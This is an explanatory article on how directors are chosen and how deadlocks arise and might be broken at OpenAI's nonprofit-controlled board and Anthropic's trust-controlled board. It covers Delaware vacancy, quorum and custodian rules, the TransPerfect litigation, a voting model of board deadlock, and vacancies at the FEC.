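# Board vacancies and deadlock at frontier AI labs: how directors are chosen under nonprofit and trust control

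## What board seats control at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are American for-profit companies that develop frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Each company's board of directors has final authority over its affairs. A nonprofit chooses OpenAI's directors, and a trust with a public mission chooses most of Anthropic's, so investors in these companies have less say over who sits on the board than investors usually do.

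This arrangement works only if someone can choose the directors. Three directors left the OpenAI nonprofit's board in 2023, leaving six, Newsday reported. The seats were still open that autumn, and some directors had clashed with the chief executive, who was also on the board, over who should fill them, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*.

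A vacancy is an authorized board seat that nobody holds. A board with nine authorized seats and six directors has three vacancies. Vacancies are routine, and most boards fill them without trouble. A board is deadlocked when its directors are so divided that no option, including any candidate for a seat, can get the votes the rules require. For example, if an appointment requires a majority and six directors split three to three between two candidates, neither gets the seat.

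### What directors decide

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board either manages the business itself or directs the people who do. Boards of large companies do the second. They set long-term plans and strategy and hire and fire the executive officers, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to directors' duties. Dismissing a chief executive takes a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting, unless the company's own rules require more, so one seat can decide the outcome. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit used this power in November 2023, when OpenAI (2023) announced the chief executive's departure and named an interim successor.

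Major transactions also come before the board, and some need the shareholders' consent as well. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the operating company must also get the nonprofit's written approval before it agrees to sell its material assets or changes the mission clause of its charter. With some exceptions, it needs the same approval before it creates new shares that vote on directors. If the nonprofit's board is too divided to approve one of these actions, the company cannot proceed. Anthropic's trustees have a weaker right to receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, according to Anthropic's account of the trust.

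OpenAI's arrangements differ most from an ordinary company's on safety. A Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, up to halting the release of a model, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, so whoever fills seats on that board decides who can serve on the committee. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Delaware Department of Justice, in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), listed both terms among the conditions on which the state's attorney general agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring.

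Courts seldom interfere with how directors use these powers. Under a presumption called the business judgment rule, Delaware judges leave a board's decision alone, even if it proves unwise, as long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted with care and in good faith.

Directors of OpenAI's operating company and of Anthropic have even more discretion because both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those affected by the company's conduct. For instance, a clothing maker whose charter commits it to cleaner rivers could choose a costlier dye over a higher dividend. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not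 one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders can sue over how the board strikes this balance, and in a company without listed shares, those suing must together own at least 2% of the stock.

Delaware courts first ruled on these duties in July 2026, when the Court of Chancery dismissed claims against a committee of directors who had negotiated a financing for a private PBC (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). The deal would raise the investors' holding from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. The plaintiffs complained mainly that the committee had not properly checked the market for a better offer. They did not challenge its balancing as a whole, so the decision does not settle how a judge would treat a board that simply ignored its public benefit. But if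 directors can hand over control on those terms and have the claims dismissed at the outset, a lawsuit is a poor way to influence how a PBC is run.

Choosing directors is therefore the main means of control. Anthropic gives much the same reason for having a trust, because the PBC form allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone besides the shareholders. The company does not expect its trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, which are left to the directors they choose.

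Some critics doubt that the right to choose directors gives the OpenAI nonprofit much control. One told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit business. The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 casts doubt on that claim, whatever the board's motives were. Still, the critic has a point that having a legal right is different from using it. A right to choose directors constrains a company only if its holder can settle on a candidate and is willing to choose one whom management would not have picked.

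### Two chains of control

The table shows who chooses whom, with an ordinary company for comparison. The Anthropic entry describes the arrangement once the trust's powers have fully phased in.

| | Ordinary company | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the company's directors? | Shareholders | Directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Trustees elect most, other shareholders elect the rest |
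| How do those electors get their position? | They acquire shares | Sitting Foundation directors elect them | Sitting trustees elect the trustees; other shareholders acquire shares |
| Who hires and dismisses the chief executive? | The company's directors | The company's directors | The company's directors |

OpenAI's chain of control starts with the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit corporation. It has no owners, so nobody holds shares in it or receives dividends, and it must use its money for its stated purpose. Its board is self-perpetuating, which means the sitting directors elect their own successors, as some charitable hospital boards do. There are no shareholders or members above them.

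On a board like this, each director votes on every later appointment. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment quoted by Willison (2023), thought OpenAI's directors had failed to agree on replacements because whoever won the first appointments could expect to win the later ones too. This is an outsider's inference, but it fits the directors' incentives.

The Foundation's directors choose the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that runs the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation alone holds a special class of stock that lets it appoint every director and replace any of them at any time. This power does not depend on the size of the Foundation's financial stake, which was 26% when the present structure took effect in October 2025.

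Only the OpenAI Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, but someone else may also be able to remove them. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, describes the board's right to appoint as sole and its right to remove as non-exclusive. The agreement with the California Attorney General supports that reading, because it applies the word "sole" to the power to appoint but not to the power to remove.

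The two boards also share most of their members. OpenAI presents the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance, and its commitment to Delaware requires only that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors not serve on the company's board. A dispute among the Foundation's directors would therefore very likely divide OpenAI Group's directors too, and neither level has a separately chosen group to settle it.

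Anthropic's chain of control starts with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) rather than a nonprofit parent. A trust, unlike a nonprofit corporation, is an arrangement under which trustees hold property, in this case some shares in Anthropic, and must use it as the trust's terms direct. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, but the LTBT is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead, as a fund for the upkeep of a family grave does. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 3556 Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), such a trust is valid without an identifiable beneficiary, and a person whom its terms appoint can enforce it. The LTBT's purpose matches the company's own, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

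The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, which carries the right to elect directors, in a number that rises by steps to a majority of the board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, describe the stock's financial value as very small in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The design provides for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms, and the trustees in office appoint the next ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The trust therefore chooses its own members, much as the OpenAI Foundation does, but it is separate from the board whose directors it elects.

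### How shareholders replace a stalled board

If the six directors of an ordinary company split three to three over an empty seat, they may stay divided for months, but shareholders have the final say on who the directors are. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*, shareholders elect directors every year, normally at an annual meeting. The directors' split does not affect the count, because shareholders vote by share. Unless the company's rules provide otherwise, the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority.

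If a board fails to call the meeting to elect directors, any shareholder or director may ask the Court of Chancery, the Delaware court that hears company disputes, to order one. They can do so once the meeting is 30 days overdue or, if the company never set a date, 13 months after the last meeting or equivalent vote. The shares represented at a court-ordered meeting count as a quorum (the number needed for a valid vote), so one side cannot block the election by staying away. Shareholders can often remove directors sooner by majority vote.

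A shareholder election may not resolve a board deadlock. If two shareholders each own half the company, they may be as divided as the directors, in which case Delaware law lets the court appoint a custodian. In a company with many shareholders, though, an even split on the board usually lasts only until the next election.

OpenAI and Anthropic both deliberately gave up part of this protection. Anthropic argues that every ordinary means of holding directors to account pushes them toward shareholders' financial interests, while AI may greatly harm or benefit people who own no shares and have no contract with the company. If that is right, a board that investors can replace every year is poorly suited to protecting a public mission. But investors could use the same vote to end a deadlock. A company that takes the vote away to protect its mission therefore loses this way of breaking deadlocks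 too, unless it writes another tie-breaker into its rules.

No outside group elects OpenAI's directors. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board of OpenAI Group, and the Foundation's own directors decide whom to appoint. The Group's other shareholders have no vote on who joins the board, though when the present structure took effect Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees, former employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation has no stock, so the rules on annual shareholder elections do not apply to it. Delaware law lets any member of a nonstock corporation ask the court to order an overdue election, but a self-perpetuating board has no members above it who could ask. The Delaware attorney general acts for the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", but has no vote for directors, although OpenAI has promised the office advance notice of significant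 changes in its governance.

Anthropic keeps more of the ordinary remedy, because its other shareholders can still elect directors to their own seats. An evenly split board cannot stop the trustees from filling theirs, since directors have no vote in that decision. But if the trustees divide over a director or a new trustee, no outside body can vote in different trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms, but only the trustees already in office vote in those elections. The company, and groups of shareholders with a large enough stake held for long enough, may enforce the terms of the trust. A sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but that would mean rewriting the company's system of control to get past a disagreement about one seat.

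## The legal rules for vacancies, quorum, removal and deadlock

The Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL) sets default rules for filling board seats, holding votes and removing directors. A corporation can change most of these rules in its charter, which it files with the state, or its bylaws, which cover procedure in more detail. A reader therefore needs both documents to be sure how a particular seat works.

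### Who fills an empty seat

By default, the directors still in office fill a vacancy by majority vote, under section 223 of the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*. They can do this even if too few remain for a quorum, and a sole remaining director can do it alone. The same rule covers new seats created by enlarging the board. Where one class of shareholders elects its own directors, as Anthropic's trust does, only the directors whom that class elected vote by default to fill its empty seats.

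The date a resignation takes effect can change who fills the seat. Suppose six directors are split three to three and one of them resigns. If the resignation takes effect at once, the other side can choose the successor by three votes to two. If it takes effect later, the departing director can still vote on the successor, and the split stays even.

Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, directors whose terms have expired stay in office until they resign, are removed or have an elected successor. A board that cannot agree on successors therefore keeps its current directors, possibly long after their terms end.

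Section 223 also lets shareholders with at least 10% of the voting stock ask the Court of Chancery to order an election if the directors in office fill half the board's seats or fewer. If no directors are left, any officer or shareholder can call a shareholders' meeting or ask the court for an election.

### Nine seats and six directors

The default quorum is a majority of the total number of directors. Reder (2021) explains in *Chancery Court Employs Context-Driven Analysis in Adopting Nuanced Interpretations of DGCL Provisions* that this number includes empty seats. The board in the earlier example, with nine authorized seats and six directors, therefore needs five of its six directors at a meeting.

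If a nine-seat board has three vacancies and a quorum of five, any two of the six remaining directors can block ordinary business by staying away. On a full board, it would take five absentees. A corporation can make boycotts harder by setting a lower quorum in its bylaws, down to a third of the seats. With a quorum of three, four of the six directors would have to stay away.

Directors do sometimes see absence as a way to defeat a quorum. In a 2020 case about a company called QLess, a director representing one group of investors would have stayed away for that reason if he or she had known what a colleague planned to do at the meeting. The Court of Chancery voided the board's actions at that meeting, partly because the colleague had deceived the director into attending, according to Potter Anderson's *Palisades Growth Capital II, L.P. v. Bäcker*.

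A board can lose so many directors that it no longer has a quorum. In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*, Laster (2020) ruled that George Farley, the last director on a defense technology company's three-seat board, had no authority when he issued himself 25 million shares and awarded himself a salary of $150,000 a year, because a quorum was two. Directors can act without a meeting if they all consent in writing, but Farley could not get around the quorum requirement by signing a "unanimous" consent alone.

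Farley could still have appointed another director. When vacancies make a quorum impossible, the directors in office may fill the seats but do nothing else (McLaughlin and McGovern, 2020, *Corporate Litigation*). He said he had tried but everyone he asked had declined. The ruling did not finally decide whether he could keep his shares, because another section of the statute lets the court validate a defective act afterwards.

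In the nine-seat example, the same problem would arise if two more directors left. The remaining four could fill empty seats, with three votes needed for each, but they could not dismiss the chief executive or cut the number of seats to lower the quorum. Reder reports Vice Chancellor Laster's view, in a later case, that directors who fall short of a quorum can neither enlarge nor reduce their board. If their documents let the board set its own size, the six directors could prevent this problem by cutting the board to seven seats while they still had a quorum, which would lower the quorum to four.

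The number of votes that an appointment needs depends on what "majority" means:

| Majority of | Six attend | Five attend | Four attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors in office (default for vacancies) | 4 votes | 4 votes | 4 votes, if they can act at all |
| Directors present (default for other business) | 4 votes | 3 votes | No quorum |
| Authorized seats (only if the charter or bylaws require it) | 5 votes | 5 votes | No quorum |

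If five directors attend a meeting, three votes are enough to dismiss a chief executive but not to fill a vacant seat. A board might write "a majority of the directors" into its bylaws without noticing that the phrase could refer to more than one threshold.

It is less clear whether four directors can fill a seat while the other two boycott the meeting. Section 223 gives that power to "a majority of the directors then in office, although less than a quorum". Four directors are a majority of six but fewer than the five needed for a quorum, so on a literal reading they can fill the seat if they all agree. But the exception may cover only boards with too few directors left to make a quorum, which is the problem Laster said it solves. On that reading, two absentees could block appointments as well as ordinary business.

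### Who can remove a director

Removing one director would break an even split, but by default the directors of a company cannot remove each other. Under Section 141, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director with or without cause. If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause unless the charter sets a different rule. If one class of stock elects a director, only that class votes on removing that director without cause.

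The Court of Chancery can also remove a director, but only if the director has been convicted of a felony connected with his or her duties, or a court has already found that the director breached the duty of loyalty. The Court of Chancery must then find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm. Ordinary disagreement over who should join the board falls far short of this standard.

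### How the rules change for a nonprofit

For nonstock corporations such as the OpenAI Foundation, section 114 of the Delaware Code's *Formation* replaces "stockholders" with "members" in much of the statute, including the sections on vacancies and custodians. Section 141 also applies to nonprofits unless the charter sets different rules. By default, a nonprofit with nine seats and six directors therefore also has a quorum of five and needs four votes to fill a vacancy. Its charter can depart further from the defaults than a company's can, such as by setting a quorum below a third.

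If neither the charter nor the bylaws state how to identify a corporation's members, section 102 treats the people entitled to vote for the board as the members. With a self-perpetuating board, those people are the directors, so they may have members' powers as well as their own.

This could matter in a dispute, because members can act in ways that directors cannot. Members can remove a director by majority vote, so four of the six could remove a colleague. They could do it without a meeting, because members' written consent needs only as many signatures as the vote would. But if the same six people act as directors, a written consent needs all six signatures.

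The voting rules for elections differ too. Under section 215, a third of the members make a quorum and the candidate with the most votes wins. If six director-members split their votes three, two and one among three candidates, the first would win, although three votes would not fill a vacancy under section 223. A nonprofit can avoid this inconsistency by specifying in its bylaws how directors vote on seats. But if the six split evenly between two candidates, or over whether to remove someone, neither side has a majority under either set of rules.

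Some nonprofits' governing documents may rule out members. Under section 102 a nonstock corporation "shall have members", but having none does not invalidate its acts. The section does not specify who could then use the members' powers to remove directors or go to court.

### Custodians and provisional directors

If a board cannot resolve a deadlock itself, the Court of Chancery can appoint a custodian, an outsider with court-defined powers over the corporation. Under section 226, a shareholder has to apply, or a member if the corporation is a nonprofit. Being a director is not enough. The applicant must show one of the following:

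- The shareholders met to elect directors and were too divided to choose successors to those whose terms had expired.
- The directors are so divided that the board cannot get the votes to act, the shareholders cannot end the division, and the business is suffering or faces irreparable injury as a result.
- The corporation has abandoned its business and has not taken steps to dissolve within a reasonable time.

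If the corporation is a charity, the applicant must also give the Delaware attorney general a copy of the application within a week of filing it. The court then decides whether to appoint anyone and what powers to grant. Unless the court orders otherwise, the custodian must keep the business going rather than wind it up.

A board that disagrees only about filling empty seats might not meet this test. If six directors pass budgets and supervise the chief executive but split over every candidate for the other three seats, it would be hard to show that the division threatens the business with irreparable injury. The failed-election ground requires no proof of injury, but it concerns successors to directors whose terms have expired, so a seat vacated mid-term might not count until the term ends.

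California has a more direct remedy for a tied nonprofit board. Its courts can appoint a provisional director, a temporary extra director who can break the tie. According to Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5225*, the corporation must have an even number of directors who are equally divided and cannot agree on how to manage its affairs. The deadlock must also either prevent the corporation from operating to advantage or put its property or activities in danger. Any director, or members with at least a third of the votes, can bring the case, and the corporation's bylaws cannot prevent it.

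This remedy is available even at a nonprofit with no members, because a single director can sue. Waiting for the next election could take far longer. California let charities without members set director terms of up to six years, and other charities up to four, according to Justia's *2009 California Corporations Code* (2009).

California's provisional director remedy, section 5225, probably does not apply to a Delaware charity, even one based in California. According to a 2005 text of section 5003 published by Justia, the general provisions of California's nonprofit law cover corporations organized under the state's nonprofit statutes and others that a specific provision brings in. A Delaware charity is not organized under those statutes, and American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about a corporation's internal governance. A director who wanted a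 provisional director for the OpenAI Foundation would need to find a provision extending section 5225 to corporations organized in other states.

Section 226 lets the Delaware Court of Chancery appoint a custodian for a charity formed under Delaware's corporation statute, wherever the charity has its offices. The section includes a notice rule for charities, which would make no sense if the section did not cover them.

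### TransPerfect: a deadlock between two directors

The TransPerfect Global litigation tested what a Delaware court would do when a two-person board could not agree. TransPerfect was a profitable translation company with more than 3,500 full-time employees. Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded it in 1992 and were its joint chief executives and only directors. Seitz (2017) recounts the dispute in the Delaware Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Shawe v. Elting*.

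Elting owned 50 of the company's 100 shares. Shawe owned 49, and his mother, Shirley Shawe, owned one, which the trial court found he treated as his own. The bylaws called for three directors unless the shareholders fixed another number, but only the founders had served since 2007. The shareholders could have elected a third director to break ties, but they were as evenly divided as the board and could not agree on one.

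The founders had once been engaged, and their hostility spread into the business. They held up each other's decisions on hiring, pay, office leases and acquisitions. Acquisitions had generally brought in 16.5% to 20% of annual revenue, but the company made none after 2013. Senior managers told the court that the feud was driving staff away.

Elting asked the Court of Chancery for a custodian in May 2014. After a six-day trial, the court appointed one to mediate between the founders. The mediation failed, and in August 2015 the court decided that a custodian should sell the company. It had considered leaving the founders to resolve the dispute themselves, but thought the harm would continue. It had also considered having a custodian break ties as a third director, but rejected this because both founders were fairly young and might stay in office for decades, with the court overseeing the company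 throughout.

Shawe argued on appeal that the lower court had used too weak a test of irreparable injury. The Supreme Court disagreed, accepting that damage to morale, reputation and customer relationships could count, even at a profitable company. It added that Elting did not need to prove injury to get a custodian, because both sides agreed that the shareholders had failed to elect successor directors. A law review article, also titled *Shawe v. Elting* (2018), criticizes the courts for reading "irreparable harm" too broadly. That criticism would not have changed the appointment at TransPerfect, but it would matter more at a corporation where only the directors were deadlocked, because the applicant would have to prove injury.

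The Supreme Court upheld the sale order in February 2017, with one justice dissenting. The Court of Chancery approved an auction that November and the sale in February 2018, according to Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc* (2018). Before approving the auction, it refused Shirley Shawe's request for a shareholder election. The Supreme Court affirmed the sale on May 3, 2018, almost four years after Elting's petition. The first decision alone took about 15 months, which would be a long time for an AI developer to go without a functioning board.

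A sale let the TransPerfect founders take their money and part, but it would make little sense as a remedy for a divided charity, whose directors have no shares to sell. A court would be more likely to consider a temporary tie-breaker. If a custodian only had to fill one seat, leave the board with an odd number of directors and step down, the objection that the court would have to supervise the company for decades might be weaker. Such a limited role would also fit the Supreme Court's view that a custodian's authority should normally be kept to a minimum.

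### Who could sue a self-perpetuating board

If a nonprofit has no shareholders, its directors are the most likely to ask for a custodian. If the charter and bylaws leave membership undefined, directors could apply as members, because section 102 would treat them as members. If the documents exclude members, it is doubtful whether anyone could apply under section 226. A director who has the right to apply may also prefer not to. A bloc that is content with the present board loses little by leaving the seats empty, and a custodian might side with its opponents.

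Directors have a clearer right to sue over who holds a seat. Under section 225, any director can ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether an election, appointment, removal or resignation was valid. This would be useful if one bloc claimed to have appointed a new director at a meeting without a quorum. It would not help if everyone agreed the seat was empty, because the court would rule on who validly held the seat, not on who should fill it.

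OpenAI Group is in a different position because it has shareholders besides the Foundation, and section 226 lets any shareholder apply for a custodian. If a split in the Foundation spread to OpenAI Group's board and threatened the business, an investor could argue that the company needed one. The investor would have to show that the shareholders could not end the division because the Foundation was too divided to replace the company's directors. Even then, the custodian would have powers over the company but could not fill the Foundation's empty seats.

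Donors, employees and members of the public have no right to apply under either state's deadlock rules. State attorneys general act for the public and, under common law, can sue to enforce a charity's purposes and to stop its directors from misusing its assets. They can also have an interest in the assets of a charity incorporated elsewhere, so California's attorney general may have a role at a Delaware charity even if section 5225 does not apply to that charity.

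The deadlock rules in Delaware and California do not expressly let the attorney general start a case over an evenly divided board. Section 226 entitles Delaware's attorney general only to a copy of someone else's application, and California's rule for divided directors names only directors and members as possible plaintiffs. An attorney general who wanted to end a deadlock would have to rely on the general power to protect charities. That would be easier if the deadlock had put assets at risk or led directors to neglect their duties than if two groups of directors had disagreed in good faith about a candidate.

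Attorneys general have more influence when a charity needs their cooperation, as OpenAI did for its 2025 restructuring. A board does not need permission to leave a seat empty, so an attorney general would have to go to court to change that.

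## Why an evenly split board stops filling its seats

A court will rarely force a divided board to fill its seats, so the outcome depends mostly on the directors' votes and incentives. In the earlier example of nine seats and six directors, suppose the directors form two blocs of three, A and B, and the members of each bloc expect to vote together on appointments. The board is self-perpetuating, so these six directors choose who fills the three empty seats.

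### What each bloc can pass and block

A candidate needs votes from more than half the directors voting, so a bloc with exactly half can block a candidate but cannot appoint one on its own. When an even number of directors splits into two blocs, both may be in this position. With an odd number, one bloc always has a majority.

| Board (A–B) | Votes needed | Bloc A alone | Bloc B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
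| 3–3 | 4 | Can block but not appoint | Can block but not appoint |
| 3–2 | 3 | Can block and appoint | Can do neither |
| 4–3 | 4 | Can block and appoint | Can do neither |

Delaware's default rule for filling a vacancy requires votes from a majority of the directors in office, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against and does not help break the tie.

### Why one seat decides the later ones

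Suppose B lets A's candidate take one of the empty seats, and the new director joins bloc A. The board is now 4–3. A has the four votes it needs to fill the eighth seat, which makes the board 5–3, and then the five it needs to fill the ninth, which makes it 6–3. Conceding one seat therefore lets A fill all three, and A can also replace B's directors when their terms end.

Each bloc may therefore reject the other's candidates even if both would rather have a full board. Suppose each bloc gains 1 point from a full board, because more people share the work, but gains 5 from winning control of later appointments and loses 5 from losing it. If B accepts A's candidate, it gains 1 point and loses 5, a net loss of 4. If it refuses, nothing changes. B would accept even an excellent candidate only if it valued that excellence at more than 4 points. A faces the same choice over B's candidates, so the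 seats stay empty.

This reasoning assumes that new directors will side with the bloc that proposed them. If directors judged each candidate separately and expected newcomers to do the same, a 3–3 vote on one candidate would not determine how they voted on the next, and they would lose much less by conceding.

### Ways out of a tie

The blocs could look for a neutral candidate, but that person would hold the deciding vote on the next seat, so each bloc has to guess which way the candidate will lean. With the values above, a bloc should accept only someone it thinks is more than 40% likely to take its side. At exactly 40%, the expected loss from giving up control is 1 point, which cancels the benefit of the fuller board. If control were worth 20 points instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 47.5%. So the more the blocs value control, the closer to evenly split both must believe the candidate's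 odds of siding with them are. If each bloc suspects that the candidate favors the other, both will refuse, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

The two blocs could also appoint one candidate each. The board would go from 3–3 to 4–4, so neither bloc would gain control, but it would still be tied, with one seat empty. Both appointments would have to take effect together. If bloc A's candidate joined first, bloc A would lead 4–3 and could break the deal by rejecting bloc B's candidate.

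US senators dealt with a similar problem at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, in December 2026, when a committee advanced a Democratic and a Republican nominee in a single vote. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, opposed the Republican and criticized the combined vote, but she supported advancing both after Republicans assured her that the full Senate would confirm the Democrat, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Senate Banking Committee Advances SEC Nominees Kristin Johnson and Steven Levine*.

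A majority can stop pairing its nominees with the other side's when it no longer needs the other side. Late in 2026, another Senate committee advanced a Republican nominee to the Federal Communications Commission with no Democratic counterpart. Democrats boycotted the meeting, and the Republican chairman replied that nothing required the president to nominate in pairs, according to TV Technology's *Senate Commerce Committee Approves Thumann Severs for FCC Commissioner*. Neither bloc on a 3–3 board could fill seats this way, because neither can appoint anyone alone.

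Finally, each bloc could wait for the other to lose a member. If one of B's directors resigns, A leads 3–2 and can fill every empty seat. Directors who see this have a strong reason not to resign, even if they would like to leave. Another month with empty seats may do a bloc little harm, but losing a member first could give the other bloc control for years.

A single change is enough to turn the tie into a large majority:

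| Change on the 3–3 board | New split | Split once A fills all nine seats |
|---|---|---|
| A's candidate joins | 4–3 | 6–3 |
| One of B's directors resigns or loses the seat | 3–2 | 7–2 |
| One of B's directors defects to A | 4–2 | 7–2 |

On a tied board, neither faction has the majority needed to remove a director, so a removal would require a defection or outside action. Once faction A has a majority, it has good reason to fill the remaining seats quickly, because a larger majority is harder to reverse. At 4–3, one defection to faction B would reverse it, while at 6–3 it would take two and at 7–2 three.

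### How fear of future deadlock causes deadlock now

The same concern about later votes can affect decisions unrelated to board seats. In *Deadlock on the Board*, Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino (2020) use a mathematical model to show that directors may reject a change they all consider an improvement.

In the model, a board of more than two directors votes on two dates, each time choosing between the current policy and one alternative. For example, it might choose between the current chief executive and an outside candidate. The alternative wins only if more than half the directors vote for it. Every option has a quality between 0 and 1, which all directors and shareholders value equally. Each option also has a type, and directors get an extra benefit, b, from options of the type they prefer. A director who represents an activist investor, for example, might prefer executives who have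 sold off divisions in the past. The paper calls a board "diverse" if no majority shares a preferred type and "aligned" if a majority does.

At the second date, directors have no later vote to consider. On a diverse board, only a minority has a special preference for either option, so the better one wins. At the first date, each director knows that a candidate of his or her preferred type will be available at the second date with probability p. The other directors will accept that candidate only if he or she is better than whoever is then in office, so each director has a reason to keep someone weak in office.

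A diverse board keeps the worse option if:

pb ≥ 1/δ + (v₀ + v₁)/2

Here v₀ is the quality of the option in place, v₁ is the quality of the better alternative, and δ is the weight directors give to the second date relative to the first.

Suppose the chief executive has a quality of 0.2, the alternative has a quality of 0.6, and neither is any director's preferred type. Let p be 0.3, b be 5 and δ be 1. If the board keeps the chief executive, each director has a 24% chance of getting a favorite into the job at the next vote. If it appoints the alternative, that chance falls to 12%. The extra 12 percentage points are worth 0.6 to each director (0.12 × b), while the better executive is worth only 0.56 more over the two dates, so every director votes to keep the chief executive even though they all consider the alternative better. If b were 4, the extra chance would be worth only 0.48 and the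 board would appoint the alternative.

Directors who cared only about the present vote would always choose the better option. Deadlock can arise when they also consider how that vote will affect later ones, so Donaldson and colleagues expect more of it when directors have longer left to serve. Concern about later votes can also cause too much change, since a board may replace a good executive with a weak interim one who will be easier to replace later.

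A chief executive may benefit from a divided board, because directors who cannot agree on a successor will struggle to dismiss the current one. *Deadlock on the Board* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the economists' summary of an earlier version of their paper, adds that an executive with influence over nominations may prefer a director who will clash with the others to one who is a friend.

The paper gives Uber as an example of a divided board. Its eight directors struggled to agree on a chief executive in 2017. Bloomberg reported a claim that Travis Kalanick, the former chief executive and still a director, would prefer a weak successor because that would improve his chance of returning. The claim fits the paper's model, but it is an allegation about his motives.

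Shareholders may want a director who does not share their interests. An aligned board does not deadlock in the model, because the majority knows it will get its way later and has no reason to block good options now. It favors its preferred type of option over ones that are better for shareholders, but only when an option of that type is available. If directors' preferences are weak, shareholders do better with a diverse board, which chooses the best option. If the preferences are strong, they may do better with a biased board than with a deadlocked one. According to the 2018 summary, the bias can then persist on a board that replaces only some directors at a time, because each new director has to get along with the biased ones who remain.

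The evidence for the model is indirect because most boards deliberate in private. Donaldson and colleagues cite research linking diverse boards to slower changes in strategy, but acknowledge that other explanations, such as directors blocking proposals out of spite, would also fit those findings. A better test would be whether diversity causes more deadlock where directors expect to serve longer.

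### How well the model fits a mission-controlled board

The model's focus on future votes fits self-perpetuating boards, such as the OpenAI Foundation's, because their directors may expect to face the same colleagues in many later votes. The model works the same way whether directors have selfish preferences or honestly disagree about which policies will succeed, as two directors might over whether an early release makes an AI model safer.

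In the model, directors agree on which option is better for shareholders and differ only in the extra benefit they get from some options. This assumption fits boards with a public mission less well. Their directors may disagree about what the mission requires, so there may be no candidate they all consider better. Deadlocks on these boards would then often be ordinary disagreements, rather than cases where directors block a candidate they all prefer.

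The main version of the model also suits a board with several camps better than one with two. It assumes that most directors have no special preference for either option, but on a 3–3 board every director has one when A's candidate faces B's. An extension with two directors is closer to the 3–3 case because each director has a veto. If they care enough about getting their way, they keep a very bad policy until a good enough alternative appears. After that, only a better policy of the same type can replace it. One side's first win is therefore permanent, much as it is on the 3–3 board, but in the extension an outstanding candidate can end the wait.

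The model differs most from a self-perpetuating board in how directors are appointed. Donaldson and colleagues find that shareholders can benefit from giving sitting directors some power to choose new ones, because directors who expect a majority later have less reason to block decisions now. But their model gives each director a fixed chance of choosing new colleagues alone, without a vote. A self-perpetuating board needs a majority to appoint someone, so appointments can deadlock like any other decision, and there are no shareholders to share the power with.

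### The Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law in civil cases, is an example of an evenly split body whose seats are filled by outsiders. At most three of its six seats can go to members of the same party. The president nominates commissioners and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms, after which they can stay until a successor takes office. Most policy and enforcement decisions need four votes. Garrett (2025) points out in *Federal Election Commission* that four votes can be hard to find even when all the seats are full.

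The four-vote requirement does not fall when members leave. If one party's three commissioners become two, the other party's three still cannot act alone, so neither party gains a majority by waiting for an opponent to go. If fewer than four commissioners remain, the FEC loses its quorum for most policy and enforcement work. This has happened four times:

| Period without a quorum | Length | How it began |
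|---|---|---|
| January to June 2008 | About 6 months | Temporary appointments expired, leaving two commissioners |
| August 31, 2019 to June 5, 2020 | About 9 months | A resignation left three |
| July 3 to December 2020 | About 6 months | A resignation left three |
| Since April 30, 2025 | 19 months by early December 2026 | A dismissal and two resignations left three |

Each of these periods began because commissioners left and the president and Senate did not replace them soon enough. Commissioners do not vote on who joins them, so a 3–3 split among them cannot keep a seat empty.

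In early 2025, President Trump dismissed the FEC's Democratic chair, Ellen Weintraub, who disputes his power to do so. She had expected him to replace her, but not to leave the seat empty, according to NPR's *The Federal Election Commission is down to 2 members* (2025). Three Republicans resigned that year, the last in October, leaving only two members, both Democrats.

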